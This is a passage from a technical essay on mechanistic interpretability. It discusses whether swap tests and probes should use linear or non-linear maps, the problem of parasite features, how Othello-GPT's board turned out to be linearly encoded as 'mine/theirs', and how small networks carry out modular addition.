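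The non-linear map's 100% scores came from new prompts with names that had appeared in its training prompts. When the names were also new, the map failed. A more demanding test set can therefore show that a map has only learned its training cases, and this check doesn't require assuming that features are linear.

### The dilemma, and a reply

Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers face a dilemma. Allowing only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but allowing any map makes the test uninformative. There are many levels of complexity in between, and no accepted rule for choosing one. Researchers had the same argument about probes years earlier. They tried several remedies, such as measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels or weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but none settled the matter. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding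 case by case. Linear maps match the model's progress more closely, which they intuitively see as favouring linear representation, but they admit that they can't justify this formally.

Restricting the map at least makes it possible for a hypothesis to fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a learned rotation to test two versions of a model for a carry variable in four-digit addition. On 64 held-out pairs of problems, the swap produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for one version and 12.5% for the other. The models may still have a carry variable somewhere else, or in a form that a rotation can't isolate. But the low scores are informative, unlike the perfect scores on random models.

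Atticus Geiger, who helped develop distributed alignment search, and his coauthors Harding and Icard give the most direct reply in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). They accept the theorem and point out that Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem decades ago, arguing that ordinary physical objects implement all sorts of computations if the definition is loose enough. Geiger and colleagues are willing to keep a loose definition of "implements", since even a very contrived map gives researchers control over the network in principle. But they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much.

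Their example uses the matching task. One circuit checks whether the first two items match, checks whether the last two match, and compares the results. A second circuit also checks the first two, but doesn't use the result and computes the final answer from all four items in a single step. We can still translate the second circuit into the first by defining the missing check of the last two items as "the unused check agrees with the final answer". But changing one variable in the first circuit then corresponds to rewiring parts of the second. Geiger and colleagues understand why people would refuse to say that the second circuit works like the first, and think this intuition is about what makes a good explanation.

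They think a good explanation should predict what happens in cases nobody has examined yet. If a child can do the matching task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by the circuit with two separate checks, we expect the child to do it with up and down arrows too, as long as they can tell the arrows apart. A map that doesn't reflect how the system works gives no reason to expect this. They cite work by Huang and others in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would get new variants of a task right.

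This reply seems to set the right standard for explanations, and it is consistent with the failure on unseen names. It leaves the dilemma partly open, because "native to how the system works" isn't a formal criterion, and Geiger and colleagues expect that some native representations will have more complex shapes. They add that nobody had yet found a variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear representation, although some linear features take up several dimensions. If that remains true, researchers lose little by starting with linear maps.

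### Linear maps can mislead too

Linear maps can also pass swap tests for the wrong reason, as *Parasite Features* explains with a thought experiment. A language model writes "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. An added neuron records whether the subject is masculine or feminine, but it has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect the rest of the model.

The first coordinate is this neuron's activation, −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the second is the model's own direction for verb number, with negative values for singular. Both sentences are singular, so the activations are (−3, −1) for the man's sentence and (3, −1) for the woman's. Suppose the learned map treats the diagonal between the two axes as a variable. Replacing the man's value along the diagonal with the woman's adds (3, 3) to his sentence's activations, giving (0, 2). The second coordinate is now positive,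 so the model continues with "are". The swap makes it look as if the subject's gender controls the verb's number, although the model never uses the gender neuron.

Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. It joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can always make this connection if the two groups of inputs are compact and far enough apart. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

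Parasite features also appear in real models. In Pythia 1B, a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation made gender appear to control verb number. In Llama 3.1 8B, which solves over 99% of two-digit additions, the same kind of map produced a carry variable that passed the swap test. This case is more worrying because researchers had seriously proposed such a variable. Removing the two dimensions found with the map lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average.

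The small drop isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. But the geometry also suggests that the model doesn't rely on the carry the map found. For the carry, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. The two could line up for ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does compute. The map could also use the carry to change answers by amounts other than 10, which makes no sense for a carry. Llama may still add with a carry, but this map didn't find one that the model relies on.

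These checks are also useful for circuits over linear features. A feature in a circuit needs an input side and an output side, and the network has to connect them. In the XOR circuit, this connection is visible in the weights, because the AND neuron reads u + v and writes along n. A swap test that measures only the final output can supply a connection that the weights don't contain.

### XORs that nobody ordered

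Linear probes raise a similar problem, since they sometimes detect features that a network has no obvious reason to compute. Rohin Shah had suggested that models which linearly represent two features also tend to represent their XOR. Samuel Marks set out to refute this in 2024, but the results in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* supported it.

Marks took true and false statements about cities, such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each one. Probes on layer 14 of Llama 2 13B could detect whether the statement began with "Alice" and whether it contained "not". They could also detect the XOR of the two almost perfectly, although that XOR has no obvious use in predicting text.

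Marks found this strange for two reasons. One is the number of combinations. If every XOR of represented features is itself represented, including XORs of XORs, then N features lead to about 2^N XORs, or about 10^30 for 100 features.

The other concerns how probes generalise. Suppose a probe learns to detect a from examples in which b is always false. In those examples a and a XOR b are identical, so training can't distinguish them and the probe will rely on both. Let each contribute +1 when true and −1 when false. In training they add up to +2 or −2. Once b is true, they always have opposite signs and cancel, so the probe does no better than chance. Real probes often do better than this on new kinds of text. If the XOR contributes only a quarter as much as a, the total still has the same sign as a's contribution and the probe stays correct. Marks's data suggested such an imbalance, since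 "not" and "Alice" appeared among the three directions of greatest variation, and their XOR only from the sixth onwards.

Besides the earlier suggestion that a network may write one feature slightly differently when another is present, another possible explanation is that XORs appear by chance in any large non-linear network. Marks tested this by shuffling the model's weights. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not", but for the XOR they did no better than the 75% accuracy that "a or b" achieves. In another participant's simulation, random networks made XORs readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature, so chance may contribute if real models store features very redundantly. A further suggestion was that early layers compute many combinations in advance so that later layers can use whichever ones turn out to be useful.

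It isn't clear how general the effect is. Marks reran the experiment on 10,000 new inputs after others noticed that some probes had scored well below 50%, a sign that the training and test sets weren't properly independent. Someone else used a different model and Amazon reviews, and got only 75% accuracy on the XOR of "Alice" and positive sentiment, compared with over 90% on each feature alone. They had low confidence in this result, but 75% is what a probe would get if the XOR weren't linearly represented. One participant proposed building a network by hand that computes many features in superposition but no XORs, to see whether probes find XORs anyway, which would test the interference explanation directly.

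Marks deliberately counted a feature as linearly represented if a linear probe could read it accurately, whether or not any later neuron read it. An XOR that no later layer uses would still separate inputs neatly, and that is enough for one half of a parasite feature.

### Three things "feature" can mean

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "feature", for which the interpretability researcher Lawrence Chan describes a spectrum of meanings. At one end, a feature is a single memorised case. Further along, it is a class of cases the network treats alike. At the other end, it is a computational primitive, a variable in the algorithm the network runs.

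Chan's example is a model that takes pictures of blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes, and outputs the kind of object. Suppose its first layer represents colour and shape, and the next layer combines them to produce the word. We can describe the first layer with two features, colour and shape, or with four, one for each kind of object. If the researcher has only twenty pictures, twenty features, one per picture, also reproduce the behaviour.

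All three descriptions fit the twenty pictures, but they predict different results for interventions. If colour is a single variable, the same change to the activations should turn a blue egg into a red egg and a blue cube into a red cube. There is no reason to expect this if the model instead has four unrelated object features. A sparse autoencoder might still learn the four object features, because then only one has to be active at a time. With a large enough dictionary, it might even learn one feature per picture.

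Chan thinks the less fundamental descriptions can still be useful. Someone checking the model for errors can test four classes separately instead of every picture, much as programmers test one example from each class of inputs. Some knowledge may also be memorised. Celebrities' birth dates follow no shorter rule, so a feature for each one could be the right level of detail.

True computational primitives are also hard to identify. Even for a small network that does modular addition, researchers have more than once revised their account of what the neurons compute. When arguments about features become confused, Chan advises asking what the network computes, and then which components would appear in a compact description of that computation that suits one's purpose. For a supposed non-linear feature, this means checking whether other features would describe the same behaviour before accepting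 it.

### Better for the network, on paper, or for the reader?

Chan's advice mentions the computation, compactness and purpose together, and each of them could be what makes one explanation better than another.

Whether an explanation is good depends partly on how the network behaves. An explanation predicts what the network will do with unfamiliar names, with half-active features or after two dimensions are removed, and we can check those predictions. The non-linear map for random Pythia models failed on new names, and that failure didn't depend on what its users wanted from the map.

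Faithfulness isn't enough, though. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that, formally, every circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. A full printout of the weights is perfectly faithful but explains almost nothing to a human. An explanation's length therefore matters too. As with XOR, a fair count of that length has to include the decoder, which was an eight-layer network in the example about the order of the names. For a circuit, the count has to include the feature directions. Geiger and colleagues see a link between length and prediction, since learning systems that generalise well often find compact solutions. This is only a tendency, and a short explanation can still be wrong.

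The reader decides what the explanation is for. Four object classes may be ideal for checking a model's errors on eggs and cubes, but someone who wants to know how it will handle a green egg needs colour and shape. Once the purpose is set, which explanation better predicts the network's behaviour does not depend on the reader. A non-linear decoder could be the better explanation by that measure if it worked on new inputs and its users counted its full length.

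## Othello-GPT: a board that first looked non-linearly encoded

For a few months after October 2022, the best explanation of Othello-GPT seemed to involve a non-linear decoder. The decoder worked on new games, failed on an untrained network and let researchers precisely control the model's output. Researchers then found a simpler, linear explanation for the same results.

### The game and the model

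In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, starting from four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps one or more opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can therefore affect squares far away, and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

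In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer with a 512-dimensional residual stream on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model learned to predict the next square from only the list of squares played so far, without being given the board, the colours of the pieces or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorised games can't explain this, because a second model trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

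### A probe that needed a hidden layer

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or blank. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% they got wrong on an untrained network. Non-linear probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong after the network's seventh layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

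Li and colleagues also used the non-linear probe to edit the model's activations. To change a disc from white to black, they adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified the disc as black, and repeated this over the last five layers. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting every missing legal move and every illegal prediction as an error. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. They concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

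This was much stronger evidence than a good probe score. The non-linear maps for Pythia had worked even on random models, but this probe worked only on a trained one. The model clearly used whatever the probe had found, even in board positions unlike any in its training data.

*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (Nanda, 2023) described two explanations. Either the model stored the board non-linearly and could compute with it in that form, or it stored simpler features linearly and the probe computed the board from them. Nanda leaned towards the second but took the interventions as moderate evidence for the first. Chris Olah had separately predicted that the probe was computing the board from a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, expected a genuinely non-linear one.

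### Neuron 1393

Nanda found the answer through a single neuron. Nanda took the first 30 moves of an arbitrary game and changed the last one, which turned the square C0 from a legal next move into an illegal one. (Nanda labels the rows A to H and the columns 0 to 7.) Nanda then ran the model on the altered game while pasting in individual neurons' activations from the original. Neuron 1393 in layer 5, counting layers from 0, restored 75% of C0's lost score by itself.

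Next, Nanda looked at the 1% of moves in 50 games on which this neuron was most active. Within a game it tended to be active on every other move, but these were odd moves in some games and even moves in others. The discs on D1 and E2 explained why:

| Square | Black to play (odd moves) | White to play (even moves) |
|---|---|---|
| D1, by colour | white | black |
| E2, by colour | black | white |
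| D1, for the player to move | theirs | theirs |
| E2, for the player to move | mine | mine |

The neuron fires when C0 is blank, D1 is "theirs" and E2 is "mine", from the point of view of the player about to move. The three squares are neighbours on a diagonal, so a disc on C0 would trap the one on D1. If the discs are described as black and white instead, the colours in this rule swap between odd and even moves.

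If the residual stream holds these three facts as linear features with values 0 or 1, one neuron can compute ReLU(blank + theirs + mine − 2), which is 1 when all three are true and 0 otherwise.

A single neuron could not compute the rule from black and white features, even with a feature for whose turn it is, for the same reason that it could not compute XOR. Suppose C0 is blank. When it is black's turn and E2 is black, the neuron must activate if D1 is white but not if D1 is black. When it is white's turn and E2 is white, it must activate if D1 is black but not if D1 is white. A weighted sum can't do this because it gives D1's colour the same weight on every turn. Some earlier layer must therefore have combined colour with turn to give "mine" or "theirs".

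This formula only partly describes the real neuron. Nearly all the neuron's strong activations come from positions with the diagonal pattern, but its activation is negative in many other positions with the same pattern, so something else must matter too. The board directions account for only 64% of its input weights. The neuron also slightly raises the score of D1, which is odd because the rule requires D1 to be occupied. Nanda suspected that the neuron detects a more specific feature that includes the diagonal.

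### Why a sign that flips every move defeats a linear probe

Suppose the stream stores the disc on some square as a number m along one direction, with m = 1 for mine and m = −1 for theirs. A black disc then sits at 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, while a white disc does the reverse, so over a whole game the two colours look the same along this direction. A linear probe can't recover the colour even if it also reads the turn. If t is 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, the disc is black exactly when m·t = 1, which is XOR again. Because the usual training objective penalises confident mistakes, the probe does best by giving m and t no weight when all four combinations of their values are equally common.

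This roughly predicts the linear probes' accuracy. On average over the first 59 moves, 34 squares hold a disc and 30 are blank. A probe that recognises every blank square and guesses every colour would get 30 + 17 = 47 of the 64 squares right, or 73%, compared with about 75% for the actual probes.

A probe with a hidden layer can compute the missing product. The expression ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) − 1 equals m·t, so two hidden neurons per square are enough. Nanda suspected that the original non-linear probe had learned something like this. That would explain why it failed on an untrained network, which had no mine/theirs feature to combine with the turn. The control experiment ruled out a probe that computed the whole board from the list of moves, but not one that computed only the final step.

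This would probably also explain why the original interventions worked. The turn is fixed on any one move, so changing a disc's colour is the same as changing its owner. Gradient descent could make that change by pushing the activations along the direction the model uses. Nanda had considered analysing the original probe's internals but expected this to be tedious, so the XOR explanation remains an inference about what the probe does.

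### Reading and editing the board with the new labels

Nanda first trained separate linear probes on odd and even moves. Both were nearly perfect, and their directions were almost exact opposites. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then trained linear probes on all moves with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". To intervene, they added the direction for the desired label to the residual stream at every layer.

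| Method | Squares read correctly in late layers | Errors after changing a disc's colour | Errors after erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, black/white | about 75% | not tested | not tested |
| Non-linear probe, black/white | about 98% | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Linear probe, mine/yours | 99.5% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| No intervention | – | 2.72 | 2.73 |

The difference between 0.10 and 0.12 is too small to favor either account. The linear account is better because adding one vector gives the same control, without a hidden layer or a search by gradient descent. It also explains neuron 1393, which the non-linear probe did not.

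Other researchers have found linearly encoded boards in Othello models. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer model and saw the same jump from about 75% to 99.5% when they changed the labels. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the board layout. Later studies start from the linear board. For example, *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reads the residual stream after layer 5 to study how to detect rule violations.

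Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, removed the probe's directions from the activations after layer 5 and trained a new linear probe on what was left. The new probe was 33% accurate, no better than guessing at random among the three labels, whereas the original was 99.4% accurate. So the model has no second linear copy of the board at that layer, though this test could miss a non-linear one.

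Hazineh and colleagues found that linear probes could recover the board even from a one-layer model's activations, but editing that board did not have the expected effect on the model's predictions. Probe accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a model uses the board. In the eight-layer model, editing worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no visible effect in the last two layers, where the probes were most accurate, probably because the model had already used the board by then.

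### From a list of moves to a list of legal moves

Once researchers had the board directions, they could look for the parts of the model that write to and read from them. They have found a partial circuit this way.

Blank squares are easy to identify because a filled square never becomes blank again, so the model only has to track which squares the players have used. In the first layer, attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) broadcast each move to later positions. Nanda and colleagues compared the vector that these heads write for a move with the direction for "this square is blank". The average cosine similarity was −0.86, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. A probe distinguished blank squares from filled ones with 76.8% accuracy before these heads and 98.9% after them.

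Ownership is harder, because every disc that was "mine" on the previous move is "theirs" on this one, even if it hasn't changed colour. Many heads attend only to one player's earlier moves, either those of the player about to move or those of the opponent. In Hazineh and colleagues' model, almost all the heads in the third and fourth layers were like this. Heads that attend to the moves of the player about to move can copy the labels unchanged, while heads that attend to the opponent's moves have to swap them.

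Jim Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, proposed that attention uses this arrangement to carry the board forward. In Maar's account, the heads take a kind of weighted average of each square's owner at earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves on which the disc changed colour. In one example, the model represented the wrong owner for D3 at move 18, although the disc there had changed colour at move 16. At the next position, attention gave the earlier change enough weight to correct the mistake. An MLP neuron then detected that the latest move had changed the colour of D3 again.

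Maar tested this approximation on 64,000 games. It matched what the attention layers wrote about a disc's owner 82% of the time, and up to 97% for some combinations of layer, move and square. Maar calls it a rough approximation because the heads evidently also do something more complicated.

The model must also work out which discs the latest move has trapped. Nanda and colleagues found linear directions for "this disc has just changed colour". Subtracting one of these directions should make the model predict moves as if the disc had kept its old colour. The subtraction reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so later layers use the feature, although editing the board directly works better.

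He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, traced how a smaller, six-layer Othello model detects that a disc has changed colour. They trained dictionaries of linear features on each layer's output and calculated how much earlier features contributed to later ones. In one game, the players put discs on three squares in a row on moves 6, 7 and 8, and the last disc trapped the middle one. Three features from the first attention layer represented these moves and who had played them. The second MLP layer combined all three, in effect as an AND, into a feature for the middle disc's new owner.

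This is close to the kind of circuit one would hope to find, but He and colleagues do not claim it is universal, and they chose cases with clean structure. Their method also treats each neuron's degree of activation as fixed when it calculates each feature's contribution, so it can miss features that work by switching a neuron off.

Finally, neurons such as 1393 turn the board into legal moves. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, counted 1,036 line patterns that can make a move legal. They looked for neurons in layers 4 to 6 that are active for patterns making one particular square legal. Such neurons covered 75% of the patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.)

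Silencing one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered its square's probability by only 1.5% on average, but silencing similar neurons in the last layer raised the probability by 15%. Lin and colleagues suggest that these last-layer neurons lower the probability of legal moves because the model learned from random games, in which every legal move is equally likely.

### Many local rules, or a few general ones?

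The model can't update the board one move at a time for 60 moves, as a programmer's code probably would, because it has only eight layers. A commenter on Lin and colleagues' post explains more precisely that the model finishes the board at about the same layer for every position in the game. By the time attention can read the finished board from the previous move, the current board has to be finished too. The model therefore has to work from partly computed boards.

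Lin and colleagues think Othello-GPT computes the board state with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule they found is that if a disc was just placed on A4, and B4 and C4 are filled, then B4, C4 and D4 become more likely to be "theirs". This goes wrong if B4 or C4 was already "mine", and later layers then have to correct the error. The probe readings for individual squares often move up and down between layers, as one would expect if the model were adding up many fallible rules.

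Some neurons in the early layers seemed to detect when a move traps a certain number of discs in a certain direction. To test this, Maar sorted neurons by these rules and then, for each move, replaced the output of every neuron with its average, except for neurons whose rule applied. If the rules were right, the remaining neurons should still have updated the correct squares. The result was no better than when Maar averaged out every neuron, except in later layers, where the procedure left many neurons untouched. Maar treats this as mild evidence against the local-rules account, but the experiment tested only one family of rules, and Maar couldn't exclude a bug in the code.

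Singh and colleagues had more success with an automated search. For each neuron, they fitted a small decision tree that predicts its activation from a few yes/no questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing such neurons with their trees mostly preserved the model's predictions, while removing the neurons sharply reduced performance.

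They also silenced all the neurons whose trees matched one particular pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a certain square legal. For squares outside the central 4 × 4 area, this cut the square's probability to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, but in only 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the square legal. The neurons are therefore quite specific to their pattern. But in most positions with the targeted pattern, the probability did not fall that far, so the model must have other ways of recognising the legal move.

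None of this suggests that the board is encoded non-linearly after all, since both sides of the debate describe steps between linear features. But it does weaken the argument from brevity. Hundreds of overlapping rules with exceptions are a much longer description of the model than three or four general rules would be, and more than half of the neurons in layer 5 have no good rule yet.

### Legal moves before the board is complete

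If the model always worked out the board first and the legal moves second, the full board should be correct in an earlier layer than the predictions. Nanda and colleagues checked this by applying their probes and the model's own output step to every layer. From around move 30, they found games in which all the legal moves were correct in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. The pattern remained when they allowed for the possibility that the model might need only part of the board, by requiring only 90% of the squares to be correct, or just those that make each legal move possible.

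Late in the game, most of the remaining blank squares are legal moves, so a shortcut based on blank squares and their neighbours might be good enough. The model still uses its board representation, since editing it after move 30 left only 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that several circuits work in parallel, or that early layers make a quick prediction that later layers refine using the board. The probes also become less accurate late in the game. It isn't clear whether having a shortcut leads the model to compute the board less fully, or whether the shortcut makes up for difficulty in computing it.

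An unexpected result from Maar also doesn't fit a neat sequence of steps. When Maar gave the last MLP layer only the outputs of layer 0 and the last attention layer, the share of illegal top predictions rose from 0.007% to just 0.061%. Most of the information the last MLP layer needs therefore seems to arrive through attention rather than directly from the board that the middle layers computed at the same position.

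### Which features are the natural ones?

Nanda and colleagues are cautious about what their result means for linear representation in general. They imagine a model that calculates gravity and contains a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance non-linearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

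Being free to choose new labels whenever a linear probe fails could make the linear hypothesis too easy to defend, because with enough freedom some set of labels will work. But in Othello-GPT, the new labels came from a neuron's behaviour, and the same simple change worked for all 64 squares. The interventions and the attention heads that follow only one player's moves also fit the new labels. The failed linear probe had shown only that "black" and "white" were the wrong labels.

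The "mine" and "theirs" directions may also have a simpler description. A linear probe learns 192 separate directions, three for each square. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that combines one vector for each square with one vector for each of the three states. It reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters as the linear probe, and using it to edit the board produced almost no errors. The linear probe's directions can be calculated from its parameters. Each of its readings is still a weighted sum of the activations, so it gives a more compact description of the linear features, not a non-linear code.

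One feature per square may be the wrong starting hypothesis for other games. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examined a transformer trained on Sudoku, where the rules apply to whole groups of cells. Its linear features were organised by these groups instead of by individual cells.

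## How groups of neurons carry out one simple step: products and logical ANDs

Neuron 1393 in Othello-GPT came close to computing an AND of three board features by itself, but many neurons don't compute such a clear function. A step drawn as one box in a circuit diagram, such as multiplying two numbers or checking that two features are both present, can take hundreds of neurons, none of which computes it alone. Researchers have analyzed two such steps in small networks, the multiplication used to add numbers on a clock face and the AND of many pairs of features at once.

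### Adding by turning

In addition modulo P, the count restarts from 0 when it reaches P, so on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right too.

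The network places each number on a circle. On the 12-hour clock, the number a would sit at an angle of 30·a degrees, and the embedding would store the cosine and sine of that angle as two linear features. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, α and β:

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α · cos β + cos α · sin β

Both formulas multiply a feature of one number by a feature of the other. A weighted sum can't do that, so this step needs something non-linear, as XOR did.

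For 9 + 5, the angles are 270° and 150°. Their cosines are 0 and −0.87, and their sines are −1 and 0.5. The first formula gives 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 and the second gives 0.87 + 0 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the angle for 2. Each possible answer, at angle γ, then gets the score cos(α + β)·cos γ + sin(α + β)·sin γ, which equals cos(α + β − γ). This step is a weighted sum, because cos γ and sin γ are fixed for each answer. The score is 1 for 2, 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, which is on the opposite side of the clock.

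The network widens this small lead of 0.13 over the neighbours by using several circles, around which the numbers advance at different speeds, or frequencies. At five times the original frequency, each step on the 12-hour clock covers 150°, and the neighbours of the right answer score −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other. The trained network used five frequencies.

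### "Multiply", confirmed on every input

Nanda and colleagues ran the network on all possible input pairs and compared the neurons' outputs with the formulas. They read the outputs along ten directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine of each frequency. The readings matched the cosine and sine of the sum's angle, with 93% to 98% of the variance explained. Keeping only these ten directions halved the network's loss (its prediction error), while removing them made the network perform worse than uniform guessing.

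For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with no term more complicated than a product of two sines or cosines, all at one frequency, explained over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

This is good evidence about which linear features enter and leave the MLP layer. (Two of the attention heads also computed approximate products, so the MLP did not do all the multiplying.) But a single ReLU neuron can't multiply, and Nanda and colleagues didn't explain how a few hundred of them together produce a product.

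In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) object that checking every input leaves the MLP as complicated as it was. They measure how well someone understands a layer by how much computation it takes to verify a claim about its behaviour. Their network adds modulo 59, so it has 3,481 possible input pairs. Ignoring constant factors, running the MLP on all of them takes about 228 million multiplications, while a check that went through the weights once and the list of inputs once would take about 69,000 operations. Such a shortcut requires knowing something about how the weights are arranged.

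### Squares, then areas

Between these two papers, Lawrence Chan, a co-author of both, guessed that the neurons multiplied by subtracting squares:

x·y = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

With x = 0.6 and y = 0.5, this is 0.3025 − 0.0025 = 0.3. Each square depends on a single weighted sum, so ReLU neurons can approximate it. Two neurons give ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|, a V shape that roughly follows a parabola, and adding neurons with other thresholds can improve the fit. The guess showed one way ReLUs could multiply, but it didn't establish that these neurons did it that way or specify how the computation might be divided among them.

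Yip and colleagues found a more specific answer in a simpler network, whose attention layer always averages the vectors of the two numbers. For 9 and 5, the average of the two points on the circle is (−0.43, −0.25), at an angle of 210° and a distance of 0.5 from the centre. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, the angle of the right answer. So the MLP layer only has to double an angle. Ziqian Zhong and others had already described this procedure, naming it the "pizza" algorithm to distinguish it from the "clock" algorithm of Nanda and colleagues. Zhong's group too had confirmed the doubling by trying every input.

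Most neurons take input mainly from one frequency, and each has a phase φ that shifts the input angle. If the average lies at angle h and distance r, the neuron computes ReLU(r·cos(h + φ)). Its output weight for an answer at angle γ is proportional to cos(γ + 2φ), which has twice the input phase. The phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle.

Five idealised neurons are enough to see how this works for 9 + 5, where h = 210° and r = 0.5:

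| Phase φ | h + φ | Neuron's output | Weight for the answer 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 210° | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 72° | 282° | 0.104 | −0.91 | −0.095 |
| 144° | 354° | 0.497 | 0.98 | 0.486 |
| 216° | 66° | 0.203 | −0.67 | −0.136 |
| 288° | 138° | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.255. The same sum comes to 0.224 for the answer 1 and 0.218 for the answer 3, so 2 wins. With more and more neurons, the sum approaches an integral over all phases, apart from a scaling factor:

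∫ ReLU(cos(h + φ)) · cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(2h − γ)

Since 2h is the angle of the sum, the right-hand side is the score from the clock example. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. The neuron's phase determines the rectangle's position, and the strength of its weights determines the width. The doubled phase works because cutting off the negative half of a wave creates a component with twice the wave's frequency. The output weights pick out that component, and the other components cancel when summed around the circle.

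### How tight the guarantee is

Yip and colleagues could now bound the error using the weights alone. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, which limits the gap between the curve and the top of each rectangle. They added an allowance for output phases that aren't exactly double the input phases. An error of 1 in the table would mean doing no better than always predicting zero.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
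|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proven upper bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The network is therefore 11 to 16 times more accurate than the proof can guarantee. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of the integration. When the rectangles are closely spaced in one place and widely spaced in the next, the errors partly cancel, but the team found no efficient way to calculate by how much.

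The bounds in the table also cover only the |z|/2 term of the ReLU, which equals z/2 + |z|/2. For the whole function, an appendix gives error bounds of 0.55, 0.37, 0.40 and 0.34, compared with 0.42 for predicting zero. The bound for frequency 12 is therefore worse than predicting zero, and the other three are only modestly better. The measured errors are still much better evidence for the integral than the proof is.

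Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points, and not all of them fit this pattern. In 100 of them, each neuron had matching input and output frequencies, and 78 of those 100 clearly showed the doubled phases at every frequency the network used. Across the 100 networks, the measured errors were below 0.1 in 82% of the cases they checked.

### A weak spot, and a repair

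Averaging two points on a circle fails when they are on opposite sides. On a 12-hour clock, the average of 9 and 3 is the centre, which has no angle to double. With a prime modulus, no two points are exactly opposite, but some pairs are nearly opposite.

This weakness helps in choosing between describing the computation as a circuit and describing it as an exotic code. One could say that the residual stream already holds the sum in a non-linear code before the MLP layer. The average for 1 + 1 lies at 30° and the average for 9 + 5 at 210°, although both sums are 2, so no single direction gives the answer, but a non-linear probe could decode it from the angle. In the circuit description, attention adds two linear features and the neurons double the resulting angle. Adding near-opposite numbers produces a short vector, so a reader who knows the circuit would expect trouble with them. Someone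 who knew only that the angle encodes the sum would have no reason to expect it.

The network partly compensates for the shrinkage in scores that the pizza algorithm alone would produce as the two numbers approach opposite sides. A formula with this shrinkage explained 86% of the variation in the scores, while a formula without it explained 98%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker second frequency in each neuron, almost always double the main one, which the label "doubles the angle" had left out. This frequency adds a term proportional to −cos(α − β), which is largest when the two numbers are opposite and the main signal is weakest.

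### Revisions since then

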